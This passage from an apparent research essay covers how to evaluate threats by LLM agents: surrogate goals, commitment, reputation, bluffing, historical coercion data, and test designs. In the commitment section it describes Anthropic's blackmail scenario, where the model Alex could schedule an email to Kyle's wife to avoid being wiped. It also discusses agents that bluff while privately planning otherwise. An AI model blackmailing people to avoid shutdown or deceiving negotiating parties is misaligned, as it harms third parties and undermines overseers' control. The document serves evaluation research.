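| Representative refuses and the threatener harms the target's real interests | −10 | −10 | −2 |
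| Representative refuses and the threatener acts against the surrogate goal | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

The representative has the same reasons to give in whichever goal the threatener targets. The threatener does slightly better by targeting the surrogate goal, because it loses 1.9 instead of 2 if it carries out the threat. But it will switch only if it believes that the representative cares about the surrogate goal.

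Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should leave threats about as attractive to extortionists as before. If threats became less profitable, extortionists might punish people for adopting surrogate goals by targeting something those people really value. If threats became more profitable, there would be more extortion. The balance is hard to get right because, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other.

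### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal. In their main example, Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. The researchers wanted the agent to respond the same way if she threatened to burn $100 of her own money. Alice would have the same chance of getting what she wants, but if the agent refused and she burned the money, Bob would lose nothing.

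They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The model receives an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt this one.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train the model further on examples in which the answer to a money-burning threat matches the answer to the corresponding ordinary threat.
- **Three steps.** The model first checks whether a message contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then answers the rewritten version.
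- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This works in the same way, except that the researchers fine-tune a model to do the rewriting.

In both three-step methods, each step happens in a separate conversation, so the model that decides whether to give in never sees the original threat. Otherwise it might realise that burning money won't hurt the user and become less willing to give in.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much money as the rumours would cost the restaurant. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threat is to waste money on something neither the user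 nor the agent cares about.

The models' default behaviour made the test harder to set up. Some seemed inclined never to give in, and an agent that ignores all threats would pass trivially because it treats every kind alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. The study's refusal rates partly reflect these instructions, so they are poor evidence of how often the models would refuse without them.

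For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers and calculated how often the model gave in. They compared the rate for the ordinary threat before any change with the rate for the money-burning threat afterwards. Their measure was the average squared difference between the two rates, corrected for the chance differences that occur in small samples even when the underlying behaviour is identical. A true value of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about three percentage points.

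Fine-tuning matched the two responses best, and the three-step methods did almost as well. Simple prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old. However, the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 refused the rewriting step so often that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

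A surrogate goal could also distort an agent's behaviour when nobody is threatening it. For example, the agent might waste its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The researchers tested for this in 1,216 situations where money might burn for reasons other than a threat. The three-step methods changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9 per cent. A simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 per cent when the model could reason in writing first, and by more than 10 per cent when it couldn't. The researchers thought the larger change would be unacceptable in most circumstances.

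Fine-tuning and the three-step methods had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step approach because it was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning and because, when the model detects no money-burning threat, it answers the original message as it would have without the surrogate goal.

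### Fewer losses from the same number of threats

Suppose all of agent B's targets used a perfect surrogate goal and B switched to threatening that goal. B would still issue 40 threats and its targets would still refuse 28 of them, so a count of threats would show no improvement. But the damage to the people those targets represent would fall from 224 to zero, leaving only the 12*C* that they lose when their agents give in.

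A count of executions would show no improvement either, because B would still carry out 22.4 threats on average. B's follow-through rate would also stay at 80 per cent. Only *D*, the damage each execution does to its intended victims, would change. Testers who care about execution because of the harm it does therefore need to measure that damage as well as whether the agent acted.

Surrogate goals could also change how often agents make threats and how much they demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies them as one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves everyone better off whatever their original strategies were. It warns that agents may start with higher demands if they expect a safeguard to make conflict less harmful, a problem similar to moral hazard. Other parties may then refuse to take part.

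In the example above, more frequent threats alone would not easily cancel out the benefit. If B doubled its threats to 80 and targets still refused 70 per cent of them, the total harm would be 24*C*, compared with 12*C* + 224 before. The new total would be larger only if *C* were above about 18.7, and no sensible target would concede that much to avoid damage of 10. Higher demands could still leave some targets worse off, and a tester would have to look at threats and concessions to notice this.

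Oesterheld and colleagues measured how the targets of threats respond, not whether threateners carry them out. The threateners were characters in written scenarios, so no AI system had to decide whether to burn the money or spread the rumours. The study therefore doesn't show how often any model follows through on its threats.

It also leaves open whether threateners would choose the harmless option. The agents in the experiment were supposed to take both kinds of threat equally seriously, so a threatener would have no reason to prefer burning money. The researchers suggest that an agent could be less willing to give in to ordinary threats, which would make the surrogate more attractive. But if a threatener ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, the agent would refuse more often and its owner could suffer real harm.

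## The case for measuring the commitment behind a threat

Counting threats can't distinguish a bluffer from an agent that would carry out its threats. Counting executions misses an agent like B from the last section, which would have no threats to carry out because well-informed suppliers would never refuse it. A third view is that testers should find out what an agent would do if someone refused it, even in encounters where nobody does.

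*Commitment* is anything that binds threateners to carry out a threat even when doing so no longer benefits them. An operator has a practical reason to measure it. If the suppliers handed their negotiations to software that refuses every demand as a matter of policy, B would go from cancelling nothing to cancelling after four out of five threats.

### Binding oneself

Schelling's essay on bargaining rests on the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so proves nothing, but he could make an enforceable bet with an outsider, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can check the bet, and has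 to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

The bet works only if nobody can undo it. The seller could find the outsider and offer him a small sum to release the buyer. The outsider should accept, because he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Schelling's remedy is to bet with so many people that the seller can't practically negotiate with them all.

Threateners can bind themselves in similar ways. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen, because it has to protect its reputation in later cases. A threatener can also hand the matter to an agent who is paid to carry out the threat and loses nothing by doing so. An operator could set up an LLM agent this way, instructing it to cancel after any refusal and giving it no authority to settle for less.

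Such instructions bind the agent only as far as the model follows them. Schelling noticed that a negotiator can sometimes release an opponent from a commitment by arguing about what it means, for instance by showing that a word like "productivity" is ambiguous. A supplier might persuade a buying agent that free delivery counts as a price cut. A tester who only refuses politely would not discover that the agent gives way to such arguments.

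Some commitments involve an action that a tester can see before anyone refuses. Schelling borrows a legal idea, the "last clear chance" to avoid an accident. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who must give way if he realises what has happened. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the model, Alex, could make a similar commitment by scheduling an email to Kyle's wife for six o'clock. If Kyle wiped Alex at five, the email would still go out. The log would show the scheduling as a tool call, whether or not Kyle gave in.

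Other commitments need no device. Schelling wrote that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had spent the night checking whether this was the right policy. Declaring war over Poland took calculation, whereas defending the homeland did not. Training might likewise have given a language model a habit of retaliating, and its messages and tool calls might not reveal the habit until someone refused its demands.

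Making a binding commitment is dangerous when the other side can make one too. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller bargaining by post, with each offer final once signed. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they may be stuck with incompatible prices and lose a sale that both wanted. The same could happen to a buying agent committed to cancelling and a supplier's agent committed to refusing. Each commitment might have worked against a more flexible opponent, but together they guarantee that the buyer carries out its threat.

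### Threats fixed in advance

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations where the parties make threats they can't go back on. In his model, each side first chooses the threat it will have to carry out if the talks fail. The two sides then learn each other's threats before making their demands. The model assumes that both sides are bound by their threats, but doesn't explain what binds them.

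The valve game shows how much this assumption affects the outcome. Suppose the price cut can be any size, the buyer has fixed its threat to cancel, and the supplier has no threat of its own. If they fail to agree, the buyer ends at −1 and the supplier at −10. Any agreement saves them 11 in total, because a price cut only moves money from one to the other. When money can move freely, Nash's solution splits the saving equally. The buyer gets −1 + 5.5 = 4.5 and the supplier gets −10 + 5.5 = −4.5, so they agree on a price cut of 4.5.

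In the original game, raising the damage from 10 to 100 did not help the buyer. When the threat is fixed in advance, the same change raises the price cut from 4.5 to 49.5, because the cut is half the difference between the supplier's loss from cancellation and the buyer's. The buyer never has to cancel, so a count of executed threats would be zero in both cases.

### A reputation for carrying out threats

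An agent that deals with many parties may be able to make later targets believe its threats by carrying out a few early on, without a contract or a fixed instruction. Economists had trouble explaining this, although it seems like common sense.

The difficulty comes from Selten's chain-store game, in which a store with branches in many towns faces a possible competitor in each town, one after another. Each competitor decides whether to enter, and the store then decides whether to start a price war. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) analyses a version in which a price war costs the store 1, letting the competitor in leaves it with 0, and keeping the competitor out gains it more than 1. The valve game has the same structure if the buyer demands a price cut from one supplier after another.

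In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it won't fight, and the competitor enters. In the second-last town, fighting can't change what happens in the last, so the store doesn't fight there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the store never fights. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) called the conflict between this result and plausible behaviour disturbing, and thought that explaining how people really act would require a theory of limited rationality.

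Kreps and Wilson found that a small doubt about the store's preferences is enough to overturn the result. In their model, competitors think there is a slight chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to letting them in. A "weak" store would rather let them in, but it now has a reason to fight, because giving way even once would reveal that it is weak and invite every later competitor to enter.

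To apply their model to the valve game, suppose a buyer will approach 50 suppliers in turn, and the suppliers think there is a 1 per cent chance that it prefers cancelling to backing down. A supplier gives in if it thinks this chance is above 0.3<sup>*n*</sup>, where 0.3 is the threshold from the original game and *n* is the number of suppliers still to go, including itself. As 0.3<sup>4</sup> is 0.0081, a 1 per cent chance is enough to make the first 47 suppliers give in. The 48th refuses, because 0.3<sup>3</sup> is 0.027, and a weak buyer then cancels with a probability of only about 10 per cent.

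If an early supplier refused by mistake, even a weak buyer would cancel, losing 1 now to protect concessions worth 3 each from the dozens of suppliers still to come. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) likewise concluded that fighting early competitors can be rational because it deters others, even though it looks wasteful in isolation.

Milgrom suggested to Kreps and Wilson that a similar effect can arise even when every competitor knows that the store is weak, as long as they are unsure whether the others know it. The effect also depends on how much the store values the future. With the valve payoffs, a weak buyer would back down at the first refusal if it valued each later deal at less than a quarter of the one before.

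This complicates measuring commitment, because the weak buyer isn't committed in the strict sense. It cancels only while enough suppliers remain to make cancelling profitable. It would back down in a test with a single supplier, but cancel if refused at the start of a series of 50. Only a buyer of the strong type would still cancel reliably at the end. Testers therefore need to control how many further dealings an agent expects. An LLM agent with no memory between conversations may have no reputation of its own to protect, but its operator might, and could instruct the agent to protect it.

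Kreps and Wilson also considered what happens when the target has a reputation to protect. If neither side is certain that the other is weak, both may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give up. A population of agents could therefore carry out many threats even if almost none of the agents wanted to do harm for its own sake.

### How often uncommitted agents bluff

Schelling imagined a population in which some people belong to a cult whose members treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everybody knows who belongs, only members can make believable threats. If nobody can tell, nonmembers can say the words too, and how often they do depends on how many members there are.

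Suppose a share *p* of buying agents are committed. They always threaten to cancel, and always cancel if the supplier refuses. The other agents never cancel, but they bluff in a share *b* of their encounters. The supplier loses *c* if it complies and *h* if the buyer cancels. It can't tell the two kinds of agent apart, so when it receives a threat, the chance that the threat is real is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

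The supplier is indifferent between complying and refusing when this chance is *c*/*h*. If it were any higher, every supplier would comply and every uncommitted agent would want to bluff. If it were lower, every supplier would refuse and bluffing would be pointless. When *p* is below *c*/*h*, the only stable bluffing rate is therefore the one that makes the chance exactly *c*/*h*:

*b* = *p*(*h* − *c*) / ((1 − *p*)*c*)

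Kreps and Wilson's formula for how often a weak store fights near the end of the series has the same form.

In the valve game, *c* is 3 and *h* is 10. If 20 per cent of agents are committed, the others bluff about 58 per cent of the time. Suppliers then receive threats in 67 per cent of encounters, and 30 per cent of those threats are real.

How often suppliers comply depends on how much a bluffer loses when a bluff fails. Suppose the damage to the business relationship amounts to a loss of 1. (If there were no loss, every uncommitted agent would bluff, only 20 per cent of threats would be real, and suppliers would refuse them all.) A successful bluff gains 3, so bluffing breaks even when suppliers comply 25 per cent of the time. They refuse the other 75 per cent, so committed agents cancel in 15 per cent of all encounters.

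| Share of agents committed | Uncommitted agents that bluff | Encounters with a threat | Threats that are real | Threats that succeed | Encounters ending in execution | Supplier's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 33% | 30% | 25% | 7.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 58% | 67% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 2.0 |
| 29% | 95% | 97% | 30% | 25% | 22% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0 | 3.0 |

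Executions increase with the share of committed agents up to 30 per cent, then fall to zero. When half the agents are committed, enough threats are real that every supplier complies, so the most dangerous population in the table carries out no threats. Suppliers also lose the most there. Someone who regards a price cut as a mere transfer might still prefer this outcome because no orders are cancelled, but that lasts only while every supplier gives in. If a tenth of suppliers began refusing on principle, 5 per cent of encounters would end in cancellation, and if they all did, 50 per cent would.

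The follow-through rate is no better a guide. It is 30 per cent in each of the first three rows, although the third has almost three times as many committed agents as the first. Uncommitted agents bluff more as committed ones become more common, which keeps the proportion of real threats constant. A tester who calculated the rate from past dealings would mostly learn about the suppliers' stakes. The frequency of threats does rise with the share of committed agents, but it reaches 100 per cent when that share is 30 per cent, so it can't distinguish between populations with higher shares.

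These results depend on the strong assumptions that suppliers know what share of agents are committed and that uncommitted agents adjust their bluffing until it just breaks even. Both may fail with LLM agents. A model that bluffed in every encounter out of habit would leave a different record, and suppliers new to dealing with AI agents could easily misjudge that share.

### Military threats between states

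Human conflicts offer a partial check on the theory. If commitment makes threats work, targets should comply more often when they can see evidence of it. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a change, such as giving up territory, and threatened military force if it did not. The dataset excludes threats made during wars or against rebel groups. It includes likely bluffs, because excluding them would mean using information that leaders lacked at the time.

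Targets complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41.4 per cent. The rate varied widely with the circumstances.

| Circumstance | Full compliance when present | Full compliance when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener mobilised troops or staged a show of force | 81 of 162 (50.0%) | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
| Threatener spent more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 (36.2%) | 28 of 47 (59.6%) |
| Threatener had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 6 of 33 (18.2%) | 81 of 177 (45.8%) |
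| Threatener was a democracy | 26 of 65 (40.0%) | 61 of 145 (42.1%) |

The gap for shows of force fits Schelling's account, since moving troops is expensive and makes it embarrassing to back down. Sechser recorded mobilisations that followed the threat, so targets that gave in at once would tend to appear in the group without a mobilisation. That would narrow the gap, yet it is still large. But governments may mobilise mainly over the issues they care about most, in which case the target might have given in without seeing any troops.

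Threats from militarily stronger states seem to succeed less often. One explanation is that the ability to do harm is weak evidence of the willingness to do it. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on more than 200 such threats, also finds that nuclear powers succeed no more often than other states. It argues that the consequences of using nuclear weapons are too serious for such a threat to be believable when the threatener's own survival isn't at stake. Sechser suggests another reason, that giving in to a powerful state does more damage to the target's reputation, which encourages it to stand firm.

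The figures may also reflect which threats states choose to make. A weak state presumably threatens a stronger one only when it has a special reason to expect success. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that nuclear threats of this kind succeed about 30 per cent of the time. They expect a nuclear advantage to affect the outcome of crises in which the two sides had not taken it into account beforehand.

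This is a *selection effect*, meaning that the cases we can observe differ systematically from the ones we can't. Sechser describes an example from the political scientist James Fearon. Attackers can see an alliance in advance, so it should deter all but the most determined of them. When a crisis does occur, it is likely to involve one of these determined attackers. Alliances will therefore seem to go with failed protection, even though we might expect a state to be better at protecting an ally than at protecting a country it has no ties to. A tester who looked only at the threats that targets had refused would be studying a similarly unusual group.

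Fearon is also one of the main sources for the idea that democracies make more credible threats. An elected leader who threatens in public and then backs down may lose support at home. Political scientists call this an *audience cost*, and it should make the leader more likely to follow through. Sechser's data give the idea little support. Democracies' threats succeeded slightly less often than those of other states, and the difference could easily be due to chance. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, by Alexander Downes and Sechser, concludes that the wider evidence is surprisingly weak too. The data sets that researchers had mostly relied on contain few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. Sechser could match only 124 of the 1,881 disputes in one of them to an episode in his own data set.

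Democratic leaders may still differ from other leaders in how committed they are, even if their threats succeed at similar rates. If democracies' threats were more believable, their leaders might demand more, and targets would then refuse about as often as before. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a dissertation based on more than 124,000 archival documents, avoids comparing different kinds of state by studying only American presidents since 1970. Its results also cast doubt on theories that threats work because of public pledges or costly mobilisations.

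None of these figures is a follow-through rate. Sechser recorded whether the threatener used force at any point in an episode, not whether it did so because the target refused. An earlier data set had an even bigger problem because it treated every war as a failed threat, including the 1973 attack on Israel by Egypt and Syria, which had made no demands beforehand. That attack was unannounced harm, and counting such cases as executed threats would make states seem more likely to follow through than they are.

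### Economic sanctions

Sanctions are closer to the valve example, because the threatened harm is an end to normal trade. Scholars long concluded that sanctions don't work, but they had studied mostly famous cases, many of which were famous because they had dragged on for years without success. Some researchers suspected that the successes came earlier, when targets changed course to avoid sanctions before anyone imposed them.

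*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers threats as well as imposed sanctions. A search of news archives found 1,412 cases. In 845 of them a state or group of states imposed sanctions, and the other 567 involved only a threat. Counting negotiated settlements, the paper classes 576 cases as successes. Of these, 262 (45 per cent) came at the threat stage, so a study confined to imposed sanctions would have missed them.

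The data support the claim that threats can succeed without being carried out, but they don't show that commitment was the reason. A target might have given in because the demand was trivial, or because it already planned to change its policy. The threatener also usually concedes something in a negotiated settlement.

Some states imposed sanctions without threatening them first, and 262 of the 567 threats without sanctions had worked, so the 845 impositions do not amount to a follow-through rate of 60 per cent. The other 305 cases had neither sanctions nor a recorded success. If all 305 were refusals and every sanction had followed a refused threat, the rate would be 73 per cent. Sanctions imposed without a prior threat make the true rate lower, and any unrecorded concessions among the 305 make it higher.

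Even this collection omits the threats that work best. American law provides for sanctions against countries that sponsor terrorism or develop nuclear weapons, so in a sense the United States is always threatening every country. Morgan and colleagues included a country only once it broke the relevant law, since otherwise they would have had to count every country that obeyed as a success. That rule is sensible, because most of those countries never wanted to do either thing. But some may have wanted to and held back because of the threat, and the data don't include them.

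### Observing commitment

A commitment is much harder to observe than a threat or a cancelled order, which is a fair objection to measuring it. Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using a bargaining tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. Asking the agent doesn't help much, both for the reasons given earlier and because a bluffer has a strong incentive to claim that it is committed.

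A tester can stage a refusal by playing the supplier, holding the price and seeing whether the agent cancels. Historians cannot rerun a crisis of the 1930s with a more stubborn target in this way. In the population where half the agents are committed, the test would identify that half by their cancellations, even though records of real dealings contained none.

A single staged refusal doesn't show why the agent cancelled. It might have been protecting its reputation, following an instruction or retaliating out of habit, and each reason would lead it to behave differently in other situations. An agent that still cancels when doing so leaves it far worse off, when no further deals will follow and when nobody else will find out is much more likely to be committed in the strict sense.

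Measuring an agent's commitment to its threats might also change how much damage that commitment does. Schelling stressed that a commitment works only if the other side knows about it, and a published test result would be unusually convincing evidence. If a developer announced that its model carries out 80 per cent of its threats when its demands are refused, suppliers would have good reason to give in to that model, and some buyers might choose it for that reason.

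## How an evaluation can observe follow-through

To claim that a model carries out 80 per cent of its threats when its demands are refused, a developer would have to refuse the model's demands many times and record what the model did next. The valve supplier example shows how such a test could work.

### A staged refusal

The tester, who also plays the supplier, instructs the buying agent to get the price down by a tenth and keep the factory running within a fixed budget. The agent can read and send messages, place orders and cancel them. The tester neither asks for threats nor forbids them.

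The cancellation function has to work inside the simulation, so that an order disappears from the books when the agent cancels it. The public version of Anthropic's blackmail test has no working email tool. In *Prism*, Thomson had a team of AI agents examine that test, and one reported that the prompt describes the tool but no software runs it. Even with a working function, a model might fail to find it or use it wrongly. The tester can check for this by telling the same model, in separate runs, to cancel an order.

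Cancelling must also leave the agent worse off, since otherwise its threat may be only a warning. A tester can't directly give a language model a payoff of −1, so cancelling has to lead to something the agent's instructions tell it to avoid, such as spending part of its budget on more expensive replacement valves.

The supplier then refuses in the same words in every run, because an insulting reply might provoke a cancellation that a polite one would not, and a good argument might persuade the agent not to cancel. Refusing every threat also avoids the selection effect in historical records. Experimental economists can't easily script refusals this way, because their field forbids deceiving participants about what another player has chosen. Testers of AI agents aren't bound by that rule, although a model may notice that the refusal is staged.

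The test run has to continue past the target's refusal and past any deadline in the threat. If the agent threatens to cancel an order unless the supplier lowers its price by Friday, the agent has to be active on the following Monday. An LLM agent acts only when the software around it calls the model, so the tester must prompt it again on each simulated day. The prompt should contain only the inbox and the order book, because asking the agent what it will do now that the supplier has refused could push it to act. The agent also needs a way to finish the job without cancelling, such as accepting the old price.

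The tester should take the result from the order book, because an agent can report a cancellation it never made. If the simulation includes accidents, the tester should also record what the agent chose. For example, in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) occasionally replaced a model's chosen move in a simulated nuclear crisis with a more aggressive one.

### Other reasons to cancel

Suppose the agent cancels after 40 per cent of refusals. It might have dropped the supplier over the price even without making a threat. To find out, the tester can add a control group of runs in which the agent cannot send messages. The agent reads that the supplier has turned down the company's request for a discount, and it can keep ordering or cancel. Any cancellation in these runs is unannounced harm. If the rate is 35 per cent, the agent's threats are weak evidence of what it will do, because it drops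 suppliers that won't cut their prices almost as often when it can't threaten them.

Preventing the agent from sending messages may also make it more likely to cancel, since cancelling is then the only pressure it can apply. The tester should also look at runs in which the agent could have made a threat but didn't. Those runs have a different weakness, because the agent chose not to threaten and may have been less hostile from the start. If the agent rarely cancels in either group, that is good evidence that the cancellations after refused threats are related to the threats.

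A second comparison tests whether the agent's concern for its reputation affects its follow-through. In one version, the agent knows that it will approach 20 more suppliers who can see what happened to this one. In the other, this is the company's last purchase of valves and nobody else will learn of it. If the agent cancels in 60 per cent of runs of the first version and 15 per cent of runs of the second, most of its follow-through depends on having future deals to protect. Time pressure should be the same in both versions, since a deadline may change an agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to reputation.

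The tester can also vary what cancelling costs the buyer while keeping the supplier's loss fixed. If both rose together and the agent cancelled less often, the tester couldn't tell whether it was protecting its budget or was reluctant to cause the supplier a larger loss.

### Asking for a plan in advance

Live tests produce little data about situations that rarely arise. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a game played by 66 pairs in which only five of the first players passed the decision to their partner. Live choices would have produced only five observations, but all 66 second players had stated beforehand what they would do if the decision reached them.

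An evaluation can ask an agent to choose its response to each possible reply before it sees the reply, which economists call the *strategy method*. For example, before the supplier replied, a buying agent would fill in a form choosing whether to cancel or keep ordering if the supplier refused, if it complied and if it didn't answer. The software would then carry out the choice that applied.

In standard game theory, people should make the same choices in advance as they do live. Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed one, and nine were mixed. But in all five studies that measured punishment or the rejection of unfair offers, people punished less when they decided in advance. In one experiment, when a player had misled them and then made an unfavourable choice, people punished that player 28 per cent of the time in advance and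 56 per cent of the time live. In another, where punishment was cheap, the rates were 0 per cent in advance and 42 per cent live.

Carrying out a threat is a similar kind of choice, so these results suggest that advance answers would understate follow-through. However, one of the surveyed experiments provides evidence against this. Players received a recommendation to withdraw cooperation from anyone who failed to cooperate. Eight of 30 choices departed from the strategies players had submitted, typically because a player had adopted the recommended strategy and then backed down when it required punishment.

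A much larger experiment, reported in *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), gave less cause for concern. More than 8,000 people played simple two-choice games online. The method didn't appear to change how often they rejected unfair offers. It did make them less likely to reject fair ones, which the researchers interpret as a reduction in mistakes. The games were neutrally worded, though, and may have made people less angry than a real dispute would.

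The methods can give different results partly because people care about more than money. Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, point out that a decision in one situation can affect how much someone values the outcome in another. The way a game is presented may also matter. Brandts and Charness mention a simple two-stage game in which people were much more likely to use or fear non-credible threats when they saw the game as a table of outcomes rather than a sequence of moves. That effect shrank or vanished in more complex games.

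All this evidence comes from people, and language models may not show the same differences. A tester can check by using both methods on the same model. The supplier must not see the form, because a plan that software will execute automatically is a commitment, and the game would change if the supplier knew about it. Even a hidden form measures whether the agent will bind itself beforehand, which isn't quite the same as whether it would act after a refusal.

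The agent could instead fill in the form and then have a chance to change its answer after the supplier refuses. In one trust game that let people change their decisions for a small fee, 12 of 80 did. If the agent switched from cancelling to ordering, the tester would see it back down. The strategy method is also useful for screening, because a tester could use forms to compare many costs and deadlines with little effort, then run live tests on the ones that seem to matter. Brandts and Charness knew of no case in which changing the experimental conditions had an effect under the strategy method but not in live choices.

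### Private plans

The agent can state on a form what it will do, but to learn whether a threat was a bluff, the tester also needs to know what the agent planned when it sent the message. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separately recorded each agent's private plan, publicly announced move and final action in games. In the valve test, before each message, the agent could write a note that the supplier would never see. If it writes "we can't afford to cancel, but they don't know that" and then threatens to cancel, it is bluffing by its own account.

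Shi and colleagues caution that such a plan is also generated text and may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour. But it does contain information that the public message lacks. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two agents bargain over road space, each writing a private note and a public message on every turn. A model sorted both texts into six attitudes, including threats, and gave them the same label on only 44.5 per cent of turns. Yet the private and public bids were often identical even when the attitudes differed, so a message can be much harsher or softer than the note without the agent asking for anything different.

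Writing a plan might also change what the agent does. Once it has written that it will cancel, that sentence is part of the text it reads when it decides. The tester can leave out the written plan in half the runs and see whether the cancellation rate changes.

### Replaying the moment after a threat

Software can save a run just as the agent sends its threat, then resume it several times with different replies. Researchers already do something similar with coding agents. In one example from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), an agent fixed a bug at its twelfth turn. The researchers returned to that point and tried a more sweeping change, which broke something that had worked. In a test of threats, the tester would instead change the supplier's reply and let the agent choose what to do next.

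In one copy of the run the supplier complies, in another it refuses, and in a third it doesn't reply. Everything up to that point is identical, so a difference that persists over many repeats must come from the supplier's response. If the agent cancels in 60 per cent of runs after a refusal and 5 per cent after compliance, its threat was conditional, as it claimed. If the rates are 60 and 55 per cent, it would have cancelled in most runs whatever the supplier did. The copy with no reply covers a common situation in which the agent has to decide whether silence amounts to a refusal.

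Replays can also distinguish between agents with the same follow-through rate. An agent that executes half its refused threats might always execute some and never execute others, or it might execute each one about half the time. Refusing the same threat 20 times would show which. In the first case, a supplier might be able to tell from a threat's wording or circumstances whether the agent will carry it out.

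The saved copy may be incomplete. In *RippleCP* (2026), another study of coding agents, a saved state includes the agent's files and the history it can see, but not running processes or open tool sessions. Before the save, a buying agent might have scheduled a cancellation for Friday. If the restored copy loses the schedule, the tester will wrongly conclude that the agent did nothing. The study also couldn't control the randomness in the model's output, so the difference between two branches sometimes reversed when the comparison was repeated. A single replay of each branch would therefore be weak evidence. *RippleCP* repeated unstable comparisons more often and kept the contradictory results.

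### What to count

Suppose a tester runs the valve scenario 400 times, and the agent makes exactly one threat in each of 120 runs. The supplier refuses 80 of these threats, chosen at random, and complies with the other 40. The table gives the main measures, with invented results for this example.

| Measure | What the tester counts | Out of | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuance rate | Runs with a threat | All runs in which the agent could send messages | 120 of 400 (30%) |
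| Follow-through rate | Refused threats that the agent executes | Refused threats | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Bluff share | Threats that the agent didn't plan to execute when it made them | Threats issued | Not directly observable |
| Harm beyond the threat | Executions that go further than the agent threatened | Executions | 4 of 32 (12.5%) |
| Harm after compliance | Threats after which the agent does the harm although the supplier complied | Threats the supplier complied with | 2 of 40 (5%) |
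| Unannounced harm | Runs in which the agent does harm without a threat | Runs without a threat | 28 of 280 (10%) |
| Proportion of harm to demand | Damage the agent threatens | Value of what it demands | 10 to 3 (about 3.3) |

Dividing the agent's 62 cancellations by its 120 threats would give 52 per cent, but this is not a follow-through rate, because 28 of the cancellations followed no threat and two followed compliance. The other 32 were executed threats. Dividing them by all 400 runs gives 8 per cent, which is a fair estimate of how often this setup ends in an executed threat. It is a poor measure of how the agent responds to refusal, because a model could lower it just by making fewer threats.

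If a tool failed or a manager stopped the agent after it tried to act, the tester should report the threat separately and leave it out of the follow-through rate. The ratio of harm to demand is easy to calculate when both are in money, but comparing Kyle's marriage with Alex's shutdown requires a value judgement. Coders may have to use categories such as "much greater than the demand".

### Estimating the bluff share

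The agent in the example left 48 of its 80 refused threats unexecuted, or 60 per cent. That figure includes threats it backed down from as well as bluffs, and it is related to the bluff share as follows:

unexecuted share − bluff share = share planned but not executed − share not planned but executed

If the agent never executes a threat that it didn't plan to execute, the last term is zero, and the unexecuted share is an upper bound on the bluff share. If the agent does execute some bluffs, the bound still holds as long as it does so no more often than it backs down.

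The agent's private notes can narrow the range. Suppose they show that the agent had planned to cancel in 20 of the 48 unexecuted cases, so the other 28 were bluffs. If they also show that the agent had no such plan when it made four of the 32 threats it carried out, the total is 32 bluffs out of 80, or 40 per cent. This is below the upper bound of 60 per cent, but it is only as reliable as the notes. Because the supplier chose which threats to refuse at random, the same estimate should apply to all 120 threats.

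### Deciding what counts as a threat

A tester has to decide which messages are threats before calculating any of these rates. Zhou and colleagues' written instructions define a threat as a message conveying that the agent will do some harm unless the opponent changes its position. An aggressive tone alone doesn't count, and a reminder that a fixed rule will divide the road if the talks fail counts only if the agent uses that prospect as leverage. Their example of a threat is "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further." A tester interested in serious harm might exclude this one, since it threatens only a tougher demand.

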